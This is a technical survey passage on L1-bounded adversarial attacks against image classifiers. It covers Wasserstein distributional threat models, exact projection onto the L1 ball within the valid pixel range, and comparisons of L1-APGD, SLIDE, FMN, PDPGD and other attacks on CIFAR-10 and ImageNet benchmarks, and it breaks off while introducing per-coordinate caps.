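Most of the theory of average limits uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution of data is from another. We can picture the n data points as piles of sand, each holding 1/n of the total, that must be moved to form a second set of piles elsewhere. A transport plan specifies where every grain goes. The 1-Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the sand can travel under any plan. For larger p, the p-Wasserstein distance W_p replaces the average with the p-th root of the mean p-th power, which gives long moves more weight. In the limit p = ∞, only the longest move counts. To prevent the attacker from changing labels, researchers usually treat the distance between points with different labels as infinite.

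This p is separate from the one in the Lp norm, which measures each move. In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) write r for the norm and say that p controls flexibility between images and r controls flexibility between pixels. An L1-bounded attack has r = 1 and p = ∞, while an average limit on L1 norms has r = 1 and p = 1. The 1 in "1-Wasserstein attack" is the value of p, so such an attack may not use the L1 norm.

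Staib and Jegelka (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, compared a pointwise attacker with a distributional attacker, who may replace the data distribution D by any distribution within Wasserstein distance ε of it. Their Proposition 3.1 states that, for a fixed model and any p from 1 to ∞,

average under D of [max of ℓ(x̃, y) over x̃ within ε of x] ≤ max over D̃ with W_p(D, D̃) ≤ ε of [average of ℓ under D̃]

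with equality when p = ∞. The distributional attacker can therefore always do at least as much damage as the pointwise one.

To prove the inequality, we move every data point to the position given by the best pointwise attack. The average loss over the resulting distribution is the left-hand side. No point has moved further than ε, so the mean p-th power of the distances moved is at most εᵖ. The Wasserstein distance is the p-th root of the smallest such mean over all ways of turning D into the new distribution, so it is at most ε. The distributional attacker could therefore have chosen this distribution, so the maximum on the right is at least as large as the left-hand side.

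To prove equality at p = ∞, take any distribution within ε of D. Some plan turns D into that distribution without moving any grain further than ε, so the loss at each destination is at most the largest loss within ε of the starting point. Averaging these losses gives the reverse inequality. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, prove that some plan attains the distance even when the distance is defined only as a limit of ever better plans. They also point out that W_p never decreases as p grows. A fixed ε therefore allows fewer distributions at larger p, which weakens the attacker.

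For the four images, with p = 2, the squares of the changes may add up to 4 × 12² = 576. The three images that need the smallest changes use only 4 + 36 + 196 = 236, but the fourth would need 900 by itself, so the attacker can no longer break it. The attacker can still break three images for every whole number p up to 8. At p = 9, the change of 14 exceeds the limit by itself, and the attacker can break only two images, just as under the pointwise limit.

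Staib and Jegelka saw the same tendency when they trained networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Their algorithm adjusted a separate budget for each training image during training, within an overall L-infinity limit of 0.1. For p = 2, 3, 4 and 7, the learned budgets clustered more closely around 0.1 as p rose, and the networks performed more like ones trained with a one-step pointwise attack. But ordinary pointwise training with a multi-step attack gave the strongest defence against pointwise attacks. Staib and Jegelka suggest that their algorithm may not have found the worst distribution, or that the model may have lost some pointwise robustness in exchange for robustness to a stronger adversary.

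Penalizing the attacker for the size of each change removes the need to compare data points, because the problem splits into one calculation per data point. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) let the attacker make changes of any size but subtracted γ times a measure of each change's size from the loss. They typically used squared distance as the measure, which makes the calculation easy if the loss is smooth and the penalty high enough. In the example, suppose instead that each error adds 1 to the attacker's score and each unit of L1 change subtracts 1/20. The attacker gains by breaking any image that needs a change of less than 20, so it breaks three images with a total change of 22 units. The drawback is that the evaluator chooses the penalty and learns only afterwards how much total change the attacker used.

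### How much accuracy falls

Bai and colleagues measured the difference on robust CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. For networks tested under L-infinity limits of 8/255, average accuracy fell from 57.66% under a pointwise attack to 45.46% under a distributional one. For networks tested under L2 limits of 0.5, it fell from 75.78% to 61.69%. The distributional attacks used p = 2, so they limited the root mean square of the perturbation sizes rather than their average.

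The drop appeared only after Bai and colleagues changed the loss that guided the attack. With a standard loss, the distributional attack left accuracy at 79.00% and 78.69%, higher than under the pointwise attack, even though the distributional attacker is in theory at least as strong. They explain that under the standard loss, the attacker still gains from changing images that the model already gets wrong. Their replacement loss is negative while the model labels an image correctly and zero once it doesn't. The attacker then gains nothing by changing that image further, which leaves more of the perturbation budget for images the model still gets right.

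Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, found a much larger drop in accuracy by dividing the search into two stages. They first looked for a nearby misclassified version of each image by stepping towards other labels, then repeatedly halving the gap between the last correctly classified point and the first misclassified one. They then used linear programming to choose which of these changes to apply. The table gives the lowest accuracy that any of their attacks reached on one CIFAR-10 network, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255.

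| Limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 84.59% |
| Pointwise (p = ∞) | 55.54% |
| Root mean square (p = 2) | 25.19% |
| Average (p = 1) | 12.89% |

On one ImageNet network, with a budget of 4/255, accuracy fell from 25.26% under the pointwise limit to zero under the average limit. The average limit allowed the attacker to make larger changes to some images. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the search included changes of up to four times the budget, or 32/255 in each coordinate. These results therefore do not mean that the pointwise tests had missed most of the networks' errors.

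None of these experiments used L1 perturbations. Le and colleagues state their theory for every Lp norm, including L1, but ran all their tests with L-infinity. Staib and Jegelka's inequality also holds for L1, so an average L1 limit can't make the attacker weaker, but the inequality doesn't show how much further accuracy drops. That depends on how far the images are from being misclassified. If 1,000 images each need an L1 change of exactly 13, an attacker limited to 12 per image can't get any of them misclassified. An attacker limited to an average of 12 can divide a total change of 12,000 among the images, which is enough to get 923 misclassified. If every image needs less than 12, both attackers can get them all misclassified.

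Training against one kind of limit may not help with the other. In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) trained five networks, which had already been trained to resist pointwise attacks, for up to 20 more passes through the data against a distributional attacker with p = 2. Accuracy under the distributional attack rose on all five, by 1.15 to 9.66 percentage points. Accuracy under the pointwise attack rose on two networks, by 2.95 and 1.98 points, and fell on the other three, by 1.43 to 3.05 points. Accuracy on unaltered images fell slightly on all five.

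The two networks that improved under both attacks were originally trained on CIFAR-10 alone, whereas the other three had also used large extra data sets that the additional training left out. Bai and colleagues think this explains the losses. In their experiments, linking the data points also made the perturbations harder to compute. The correct size of each perturbation depended on a quantity that was computed from the whole training set and changed after every update of the network. Recomputing it each time would have been too slow, so they estimated it from a random tenth of the images.

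An average limit is more natural when the concern is that the data set is unrepresentative. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025) trains a trading strategy on price paths and lets the budget vary between paths, as long as the p-mean of the budgets stays fixed. In that setting, the market may behave differently from the sample as a whole, and no attacker is altering individual paths.

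Staib and Jegelka give a similar argument for images. If the true distribution is within ε₁ of the training sample, a model that resists distributional attacks of size ε₁ + ε₂ on the sample also resists pointwise attacks of size ε₂ on new data. But ε₁ may be enormous. In their 2023 paper, Bai and colleagues quote a general bound that shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d) for N images with d coordinates. With d = 3,072, going from one image to 50,000 reduces the bound by less than half a percent. They note that better bounds exist under additional assumptions.

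### Does one budget suit every input?

A pointwise limit can vary with the input, as in ‖A(x) − x‖₁ ≤ ε(x), and finding the worst case would still split into a separate problem for each data point. The argument for varying ε is that the same amount of change can matter a great deal for one input and very little for another.

Muthukumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a photograph of a rose hip. Noise, blur and stronger colours with an L-infinity norm of 240/255 leave it recognisable, but another perturbation of exactly the same size turns it into a picture of something else. A budget large enough to allow the harmless changes must also allow the harmful one. Their alternative measures how far a perturbation moves the image towards training images from other classes. For a reference image x̃ with a different label, let u be the direction from x to x̃, scaled to length 1. The threat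 of a perturbation δ is

the largest value, over all the reference images, of max(δ·u, 0) ÷ (β‖x̃ − x‖₂)

β is set to 1/2. Suppose the only reference image is a picture of a cat, at an L2 distance of 10 from a picture of a dog. Moving the dog picture 5 units straight towards the cat picture gives a threat of 5 ÷ (0.5 × 10) = 1, so a limit of 1 lets the attacker go halfway. Moving it directly away from the cat picture, or at right angles to that direction, gives a threat of zero however large the change.

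In tests on ImageNet, this measure separated most common image corruptions from real changes of class, but the L-infinity norm did not. Its values are harder to compare across studies because an L1 norm depends only on the two versions of an image, while this measure also depends on the training data, the choice of reference images and β. With β = 1, a limit of 1 would let the attacker turn the dog into the cat. Muthukumar and colleagues use 50 reference images per class, or nearly 50,000 for each ImageNet picture, and chose both the reference images and β by rules of thumb. An exact version would require knowing the true label of every possible image.

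Varying the budget is less of a problem during training. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) replaces a fixed budget of 8/255 with one based on how confident the network is about each example compared with the rest of the batch (the small group of examples it is learning from at that moment). *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) gives half of each batch the full budget and the other half none, according to the direction of the perturbations. Using only two values saves time because the program can reuse images it has already computed. In both methods, an example's budget depends on which other examples are in its batch. Researchers can still compare the finished models if they test them all with the same fixed ε.

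The choice of budgets can decide a test's result, even when the average budget stays the same. For the four images that need changes of 2, 6, 14 and 30, the model's robust accuracy is 100% with budgets of 1, 5, 13 and 29, but 25% with budgets of 2, 6, 14 and 26. Both sets average 12. Anyone who reports results with input-dependent budgets therefore has to fix the rule for ε(x) before testing and publish it with the score. Reporting robust accuracy at several fixed values of ε is simpler, and other researchers can repeat the test without knowing anything about the rest of the data. For these images, robust accuracy is 75% at ε = 2, 50% at 12, 25% at 14 and zero at 30.

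## How attacks search within the L1 limit

Most strong L1 attacks build a perturbation in many small steps, each of which changes the image in a direction that raises the loss. If a step takes the perturbation outside the L1 limit, the attack moves it back inside. The perturbed image must also keep every coordinate within its valid range. Earlier attacks enforced these two constraints one after the other, which often made the perturbation smaller than the limit allowed. L1-APGD, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Mind the Box*, enforces them together. In comparisons from 2025 and 2026, it is still among the strongest L1 attacks, along with PDPGD and FMN, which look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error.

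### Projected gradient descent

An attacker who can see inside a network can compute the gradient of the loss, which contains one number for each coordinate. If the number for a coordinate is 3, raising that coordinate by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03. This estimate is reliable only for small changes, so the attacker takes a step, recomputes the gradient at the new point and steps again.

The standard method of this kind is projected gradient descent (PGD). The name comes from training, where the same method lowers the loss, whereas an attacker uses it to raise the loss. Starting from a perturbation δ, each iteration has three parts:

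1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at x + δ.
2. Take a step to v = δ + η·s(g), where η is the step size and s(g) is a direction based on the gradient.
3. Replace v with the nearest perturbation that satisfies the constraints. This is the projection.

Projection replaces a perturbation that exceeds the limit with the nearest allowed one, measured by L2 distance whichever norm sets the limit. Because every iteration ends with a projection, the attacker can stop after any iteration and still have an allowed perturbation.

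The projection depends on the shape of the ball. For L-infinity, it cuts every change larger than ε down to ε. For L2, it shrinks all the changes by the same factor. For L1, it subtracts the same amount λ from the size of every change and sets any change smaller than λ to zero, which is called soft thresholding. Suppose the budget is 0.5 and a step produces the changes (0.6, 0.3, 0), with an L1 norm of 0.9. Subtracting λ = 0.2 from the first two changes gives (0.4, 0.1, 0), with a norm of 0.5. Shrinking both by the same factor would give about (0.33, 0.17, 0), which also has a norm of 0.5 but is slightly further from (0.6, 0.3, 0).

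### The L1 ball and the valid range

The set of allowed perturbations is the part of the L1 ball that keeps the image in the valid range:

S = {δ : ‖δ‖₁ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i}

The shape of S depends on the image. A coordinate at 0.9 can fall by 0.9 but rise by only 0.1.

Croce and Hein point out that the valid range matters most for L1, because the usual L1 budget is much larger than the others. On CIFAR-10, the L-infinity budget is 8/255, so the range affects only coordinates within 8/255 of either end. The L-infinity budget and the range also apply to each coordinate separately, so clipping each change to the budget and then each resulting value to the range gives the exact projection. With the L2 budget of 0.5, the attacker can still change any one coordinate by the full budget, because every coordinate can move by 0.5 in at least one direction.

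An attack with an L1 budget of 12 cannot use the whole budget on one coordinate, because no coordinate can change by more than 1. An attack designed for the L1 ball alone steps towards the ball's corners, where one coordinate changes by 12, so none of the corners is an image.

### Projecting exactly

The simplest way to satisfy both the L1 limit and the valid input range is to project the perturbation onto the L1 ball and then clip the perturbed input, which moves any coordinate outside the range to the nearest end of it. The result always satisfies both constraints because clipping only makes changes smaller, but it may not be the allowed perturbation nearest to the one before projection.

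For the image x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.2), a proposed change v = (0.6, 0.3, 0) and a budget of 0.5, projecting v onto the L1 ball gives (0.4, 0.1, 0). Pixel values cannot exceed 1, so the first can rise by only 0.1, and clipping gives (0.1, 0.1, 0), with an L1 norm of 0.2. The projection reduced the second change from 0.3 to 0.1 to meet the budget, but clipping then left 0.3 of that budget unused.

The exact projection takes the valid range into account from the start. Let aᵢ be the size of the proposed change to coordinate i, and let γᵢ be the room that coordinate has in the proposed direction. The nearest allowed perturbation never reverses the direction of a change, so only the sizes wᵢ remain to be chosen. The problem is to minimise

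½(a₁ − w₁)² + … + ½(a_d − w_d)²

subject to 0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ γᵢ for every i and w₁ + … + w_d ≤ ε.

The budget is the only constraint that links the coordinates. To separate them, we can replace the budget with a charge of λ per unit of change. Each coordinate then has its own problem, which is to minimise ½(aᵢ − wᵢ)² + λwᵢ. The slope of this expression is wᵢ − aᵢ + λ, which is zero at wᵢ = aᵢ − λ. If that value is negative, the best size is zero, and if it exceeds γᵢ, the best size is γᵢ. So the solution is soft thresholding with a cap on each coordinate:

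wᵢ = max(0, min(aᵢ − λ, γᵢ))

If these sizes add up to at most ε when λ = 0, they are the answer. Otherwise, we raise λ until they add up to exactly ε. No other allowed choice can be nearer to v, because the sizes in any allowed choice add up to at most ε, so its total charge is no higher. If it were also nearer, its distance plus charge would be below the minimum, which is impossible.

In the example, the caps are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. With λ = 0, the sizes are 0.1, 0.3 and 0, which add up to 0.4 and fit the budget. The exact projection is therefore (0.1, 0.3, 0). It doesn't use the remaining 0.1 of the budget because the range cut short only the first change, and that coordinate is already at its cap. With a smaller budget of 0.3, λ has to be 0.1.

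| Budget | Project onto the ball, then clip | Exact projection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.1, 0.1, 0), norm 0.2 | (0.1, 0.3, 0), norm 0.4 |
| 0.3 | (0.1, 0, 0), norm 0.1 | (0.1, 0.2, 0), norm 0.3 |

Reversing the order doesn't always solve the problem. With a budget of 0.3, clipping first gives (0.1, 0.3, 0), and projecting that onto the ball gives (0.05, 0.25, 0). The result uses the whole budget, but its L2 distance from v is about 0.55, compared with 0.51 for the exact projection.

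Croce and Hein proved that projecting and then clipping never gives a larger L1 norm than the exact projection, and that under fairly weak conditions it gives a strictly smaller one. They also simulated steps from random images. When a step changed fewer than about 50 coordinates, the exact projection stayed on the surface of the ball, while projecting and then clipping gave points far inside it. An attack that projects and then clips therefore has difficulty reaching large parts of the allowed set.

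The exact method takes little extra time. As λ rises, the sum of the sizes falls in straight-line segments, and the slope can change only where λ equals aᵢ or aᵢ − γᵢ for some coordinate i. Croce and Hein's algorithm sorts these 2d values and works through them until it finds the segment that contains the right λ. Its running time grows in proportion to d log d, as does that of the standard sorting method for projecting onto the L1 ball alone. Shirian and colleagues instead find λ by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.

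### The best step

The valid range also affects which direction the attack should step in. For a small enough change δ, the loss rises by about g·δ, where g is the gradient. The best step is therefore the same as for a linear classifier with weights g: it pushes coordinates to the end of their range, starting with the largest |gᵢ|, until the budget runs out.

Suppose the gradient for the same image is (3, −2, 1) and the budget is 0.5. Raising the first coordinate increases the linearised loss fastest, but that coordinate can rise by only 0.1 within the valid range. The remaining 0.4 goes into lowering the second, which can fall by up to 0.5. The best step is (0.1, −0.4, 0), which raises the linearised loss by 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1. Without the valid range, the best step would be (0.5, 0, 0), which would raise it by 1.5. Clipping that step to the range leaves (0.1, 0, 0), which raises it by only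 0.3.

So the valid range forces the change onto several coordinates. Croce and Hein calculated how many coordinates the best step changes on average if every coordinate of the image is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1. With a budget of ε = 12 and about 3,000 coordinates, the average is about 24.7. This is close to 2ε because each coordinate has room to change by 0.5 on average.

Frank–Wolfe methods use the best step to avoid projection. They find the point v of the allowed set that would raise the linearised loss most, then move part of the way towards it, to (1 − γ)δ + γv, where γ is between 0 and 1. Because the set is convex, the new point is always allowed. Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks*, tested these methods on a CIFAR-10 network that classified 94.37% of unaltered images correctly.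 With an L1 budget of 64/255, ten Frank–Wolfe iterations lowered accuracy to 92.08%, while ten PGD iterations lowered it only to 94.19%.

The budget in that test was about a fiftieth of the usual 12. The PGD attack had almost no effect because it spread this budget over nearly 3,000 coordinates on average. Korotkova and Katrutsa did not compare Frank–Wolfe with SLIDE or L1-APGD, two versions of PGD designed for L1, so their results don't show that avoiding projection gives a stronger attack.

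### SLIDE

If PGD follows the steepest direction for the L1 ball alone, each iteration changes just one coordinate. Tramèr and Boneh, in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), showed that this is very inefficient and designed an alternative called SLIDE (sparse L1 descent). At each iteration, SLIDE changes a fixed share of the coordinates, those with the largest absolute gradients, all by the same amount. It skips any coordinate already at the end of its range if the gradient points further out.

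In Croce and Hein's tests on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 12, SLIDE by default selected 1% of the coordinates, or about 31, and changed each by about 0.1 per step. Of the five shares tested, from 0.1% to 10%, 1% gave the strongest attack on eight of twelve models, 3% on three and 0.1% on one. On one model trained to resist L-infinity attacks, accuracy under attack was 14.2% with a share of 1% and 59.4% with 10%.

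SLIDE also projects onto the L1 ball and then clips. On the two models where Croce and Hein compared the versions, switching to the exact projection made the attack slightly stronger.

### L1-APGD

L1-APGD is an adaptation of Auto-PGD, an attack for L2 and L-infinity that sets its own step size. The L1 version also sets the number of coordinates to change. It starts with steps that alter many coordinates, which raises the loss quickly, and later alters fewer. For a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 12, it works as follows:

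1. Begin with steps that change a fifth of the coordinates (614) and a step size of 12, equal to the whole budget.
2. At each iteration, select the coordinates with the largest absolute gradients, change them all by the same amount in the directions that raise the loss, and apply the exact projection. Keep a record of the perturbation with the highest loss so far.
3. After every 4% of the iterations, count the coordinates that the best perturbation changes, and divide by 1.5. The next steps change that many coordinates.
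4. At the same time, adjust the step size. If the number of coordinates per step has fallen by more than 5% since the last adjustment, set the step size to 12 and restart from the best perturbation. Otherwise, divide the step size by 1.5, but don't let it fall below 1.2.

Suppose the best perturbation changes 600 coordinates at the first adjustment. The next steps change 400, well below 614, so the step size stays at 12. If the best perturbation changes 585 coordinates at the second adjustment, the next steps change 390. This is only 2.5% fewer than before, so the step size drops to 8.

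Croce and Hein reason that sparser steps can reach parts of the allowed set that denser steps can't, so large steps remain useful while the number of coordinates changed per step is falling. Once that number stops falling, the step size is probably too large for further progress. The method doesn't fix how many coordinates the final steps change, but on average they change around 2ε, close to the number calculated for the best step.

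The full version of the attack also shrinks its search region in stages. It runs the first 30% of its iterations in an L1 ball of radius 3ε, the next 30% in a ball of radius 2ε and the last 40% in the ball of radius ε, always within the valid range. At the start of each new stage, it projects the best perturbation so far onto the smaller region.

The perturbations that raise the loss most tend to lie on the edges and corners of the allowed L1 ball, which an attack may need many iterations to reach. In a larger ball, the same perturbations lie in the interior and are easier to reach. The L1 limit applies only to the perturbation the attack returns, so the perturbation may exceed the budget during the first 60% of the iterations.

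On two CIFAR-10 models, 25 iterations of L1-APGD with a single radius lowered accuracy further than 100 iterations of SLIDE or of another L1 version of PGD. Croce and Hein used a ten-iteration version of L1-APGD to train a model to resist L1 attacks.

### Attacks that look for the smallest perturbation

L1-APGD and SLIDE are fixed-budget attacks, which look for the highest loss within a given budget ε. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, so one run gives an upper estimate of the model's robust accuracy at every budget.

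The elastic-net attack (EAD) minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

c × (a loss that is low once the model makes an error) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

After each gradient step, EAD applies soft thresholding with a fixed threshold β, whereas a projection chooses the threshold λ to meet the budget. The size of EAD's perturbation therefore depends on c, the weight on the misclassification loss. If c is too small, the model may still classify the image correctly, and if c is too large, the perturbation is bigger than necessary. EAD runs several times on each image to find a suitable c. In Croce and Hein's tests, it tried nine values of c and so used nine times as many iterations as most of the other attacks.

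FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, treats the boundary between two labels as flat near the current point. It calculates the nearest point on that flat boundary within the valid range and moves towards it, while staying close to the original image. Once the model makes an error, FAB moves part of the way back to the original and repeats.

FMN, the fast minimum-norm attack, takes gradient steps and projects the perturbation onto a ball whose radius keeps changing. If the current perturbation causes an error, FMN shrinks the ball to look for a smaller perturbation. Otherwise, it enlarges the ball. The adjustments become smaller over time, so the radius settles near the size of the smallest successful perturbation the attack can find.

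Primal-dual proximal gradient descent (PDPGD), which Matyasko and Chau introduced in 2021, adjusts the relative weight of causing an error and keeping the perturbation small as it changes the image, so it doesn't need a separate run for each weight. For L1, the proximal step is again soft thresholding.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) combines L1-APGD with FMN's changing radius. The resulting attack, APGD-min, keeps L1-APGD's exact projection and adaptive number of coordinates. It estimates the first radius using the dual norm of the gradient, just as dividing a linear classifier's score by the dual norm of its weights gives the distance to the decision boundary.

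### Searching without gradients

All these attacks depend on gradients, but some networks' gradients give little indication of how to cause an error, and an attacker may see only a model's outputs. Square Attack needs only the score the model gives each label. It makes a random change in a square region of the image, keeps the change if it reduces the correct label's lead over the best wrong label, and tries again. The squares get smaller as the search goes on.

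In Croce and Hein's L1 version of Square Attack, each trial picks two square windows at random. It removes the change from one window and moves that part of the budget to the other, along with some of the unused budget, if there is any. The original Square Attack clips its changes to the valid range, but this worked poorly for L1. Croce and Hein therefore multiply the whole proposed perturbation by three and then apply the exact projection, which makes the result sparser and the attack stronger.

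L1-AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- L1-APGD with cross-entropy, the standard training loss, in five runs of 100 iterations
- L1-APGD with a loss that compares the correct label with a chosen wrong one, in five runs of 100 iterations
- a targeted version of FAB, in nine runs of 100 iterations, each aimed at a different wrong label
- the L1 Square Attack, with 5,000 queries to the model

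An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. The combination is stronger than any single attack because the attacks fail on different images. One CIFAR-10 model's accuracy was 34.7%, 34.5%, 42.4% and 56.8% under the four attacks separately, and 31.0% under all four combined.

### How the attacks compared in 2021

Croce and Hein tested eight attacks on twelve CIFAR-10 models, using 1,000 images and a budget of 12. Besides the attacks already described, they tested ALMA, B&B and the Pointwise Attack. ALMA is another minimum-norm attack. B&B starts from a misclassified image and follows the boundary between labels towards the original image. The Pointwise Attack uses no gradients and restores changed coordinates to their original values as long as the image stays misclassified.

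The table gives the accuracy of four of the models under each attack, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks. Three of these models were trained against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks respectively. The fourth used a defence called k-winners-take-all, which makes gradients unreliable. Most of the gradient attacks ran for 100 iterations.

| Attack | L1 training | L2 training | L-infinity training | k-winners-take-all |
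|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 91.5% | 88.7% | 79.4% |
| L1-APGD | 61.3% | 30.2% | 8.0% | 41.4% |
| B&B | 62.4% | 36.8% | 12.2% | 72.6% |
| EAD | 64.6% | 40.3% | 14.5% | 44.9% |
| ALMA | 65.0% | 46.4% | 19.4% | 74.5% |
| SLIDE | 66.6% | 35.1% | 14.2% | 33.3% |
| FAB | 67.5% | 39.9% | 20.9% | 78.9% |
| L1 Square Attack | 71.8% | 52.7% | 28.0% | 20.2% |
| Pointwise Attack | 79.7% | 71.7% | 57.6% | 36.2% |

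L1-APGD was the strongest attack on eleven of the twelve models. The exception was the k-winners-take-all model, where FAB had almost no effect and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, cut accuracy from 79.4% to 20.2%. This result is the best argument for including a gradient-free attack in L1-AutoAttack, even though Square Attack was much weaker than L1-APGD on the other models.

L1-APGD's lead shrank with more computation. Croce and Hein compared ten runs each of B&B and SLIDE with five runs of L1-APGD for each of its two losses. B&B reduced the L1-trained model's accuracy to 59.9%, compared with 60.3% for L1-APGD, a difference of four images. But B&B was slower, taking 149 seconds for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in the 100-iteration test, while L1-APGD took 27. On ImageNet, B&B took about an hour and L1-APGD about four minutes.

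L1-AutoAttack also reduced accuracy more than a combination of five rival attacks on seven of the twelve models, even though the combination used more than twice as much computation in total. The two tied on one model, and L1-AutoAttack was at most 0.7 percentage points behind on the other four.

Croce and Hein designed both L1-APGD and L1-AutoAttack, so a comparison by other researchers is stronger evidence.

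### Which attacks lead now

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, including 21 implementations for L1 on CIFAR-10. Each attack could use at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting both the forward passes that compute outputs and the backward passes that compute gradients. This allows roughly 1,000 iterations of a simple gradient attack.

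To compare fixed-budget attacks with minimum-norm ones, Cinà and colleagues searched for the smallest budget at which each fixed-budget attack succeeded. For L1, they started at 10, halved the budget after a success and doubled it after a failure. Once they had both a success and a failure, they repeatedly tested the midpoint between the smallest budget that had succeeded and the largest that had failed. For example, if an image needs a budget of 3, the attack succeeds at 10 and 5 and fails at 2.5, so the next budget is 3.75. The ten trials together had to stay within the 2,000 passes.

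The benchmark's score, called optimality, compares the perturbations an attack finds with the smallest found by any tested attack. Suppose a model classifies three images correctly, and the smallest known successful perturbations have norms of 2, 4 and 6, which average 4. An attack that finds perturbations with norms of 3, 4 and 6 averages 4.33. Its score is the gap between 6, the largest of the best known norms, and its own average, divided by the gap between 6 and the best known average. That is (6 − 4.33)/(6 − 4), or about 83%. An attack that always matches the best known result scores 100%, and one that finds nothing smaller than 6 scores zero.

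The table gives the five highest L1 scores, averaged over five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. Targeted APGD tries several wrong labels and keeps the best result.

| Rank | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | L1-APGD, 98.0% |
| 2 | L1-APGD, 90.9% | PDPGD, 97.3% |
| 3 | FMN, 90.4% | Targeted APGD, 94.8% |
| 4 | Targeted APGD, 85.4% | ALMA, 92.5% |
| 5 | EAD, 70.0% | EAD, 90.7% |

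L1-APGD did well even though it was designed for a fixed budget. But on ImageNet it took about three times as long as PDPGD, partly because it had to search over budgets. No attack reached 100%, so Cinà and colleagues suggest combining attacks, as L1-AutoAttack does.

Some attacks' scores varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. ALMA scored 97% on an undefended CIFAR-10 model but 17% on the k-winners-take-all model. Two implementations of FAB scored 10% and 2% on the k-winners-take-all model, which agrees with Croce and Hein's finding that FAB barely affected it. FMN scored at least 91% on four of the CIFAR-10 models but 75% on the fifth, which had a certified defence. PDPGD ranked first because it scored at least 90% on all five.

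Some low scores come from the software rather than the method. L1-APGD scored 90.9% in its original code but about 26% in ART, a widely used library. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to a default setting in ART that starts the attack from five different random points at every budget. The attack therefore uses up its passes before it can try smaller budgets.

B&B has a similar problem. On the undefended CIFAR-10 model, it succeeded on only 5% of the images and made no backward passes, so it probably never found a misclassified image to start from. Croce and Hein had run into this problem before and solved it by starting B&B from random photographs. B&B's low rank in AttackBench is therefore weak evidence against the method. The benchmark also leaves out SLIDE and, because it covers only attacks that use gradients, Square Attack.

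*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench as a leaderboard that researchers can keep extending. A new attack can change the scores of older attacks, because any smaller perturbation it finds for an image becomes the new standard for that image.

In a 2026 experiment, Shirian and colleagues compared L1-APGD, FMN and SLIDE on six undefended models. The L1 budget was 4 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar data set with 100 classes) and 20 for ImageNet. The table gives attack success rates, so higher numbers mean stronger attacks.

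| Data set and model | L1-APGD | FMN | SLIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 96.04% | 95.98% | 90.80% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 96.91% | 96.40% | 89.31% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 97.48% | 96.15% | 93.34% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 97.38% | 92.22% | 91.40% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 89.03% | 89.69% | 86.29% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 63.50% | 76.00% | 71.12% |

L1-APGD led on all four CIFAR models, though by less than one percentage point on CIFAR-10. FMN led on both ImageNet models. On ViT-B/16, a transformer and the only non-convolutional network in the table, L1-APGD was 12.5 points behind FMN and also behind SLIDE. L1-APGD's success rate on this model rose to 67.25% when Shirian and colleagues limited how far each coordinate could move. Every perturbation allowed under the extra limit was also allowed without it, so the original search had missed successful perturbations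 within its budget. An evaluator who had run only L1-APGD on this model would have overestimated its robust accuracy.

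## How concentrated L1 perturbations are in practice

An L1 limit lets an attacker make a few large changes, but attacks on ordinary image classifiers usually succeed without them. In tests by Shirian and colleagues, three L1 attacks kept at least 95% of their success when no coordinate could change by more than 32/255, about an eighth of its range. On models trained to resist attacks, some attacks depended on larger changes.

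Chen and colleagues wrote that L1 distortion encourages sparsity, and Croce and Hein described L1 changes as "very sparse". For a linear classifier, the best L1 perturbation changes as few coordinates as the valid range allows. Neural networks aren't linear, though, so only experiments can show how much an attacker gains from concentrating the change.

### Effective support

The L0 count is a poor measure of concentration because it ignores the size of each change. Shirian and colleagues use the effective support instead:

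S(δ) = ‖δ‖₁² / ‖δ‖₂²

If k coordinates all change by the same amount a, the effective support is (ka)²/(ka²) = k. If the changes are unequal, it is smaller than the number of changed coordinates, but never below 1. Lopes proposed this ratio in *Estimating Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing* (2012) as a measure of sparsity that tiny values barely affect.

The perturbations in the table all have an L1 norm of 4.

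| Perturbation | Coordinates changed | Sum of squares | Effective support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four coordinates change by 1 each | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 400 coordinates change by 0.01 each | 400 | 0.04 | 400 |
| Four coordinates change by 0.9 each and 400 by 0.001 each | 404 | about 3.24 | about 4.9 |

The last perturbation changes 404 coordinates, but four of them account for 90% of its L1 norm, so its effective support is close to 4.

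### A cap on each coordinate

To find out how much attacks need large changes, Shirian and colleagues kept the L1 budget ε and added a cap c on the change to each coordinate:

‖δ‖₁ ≤ ε, with |δᵢ| ≤ c and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i

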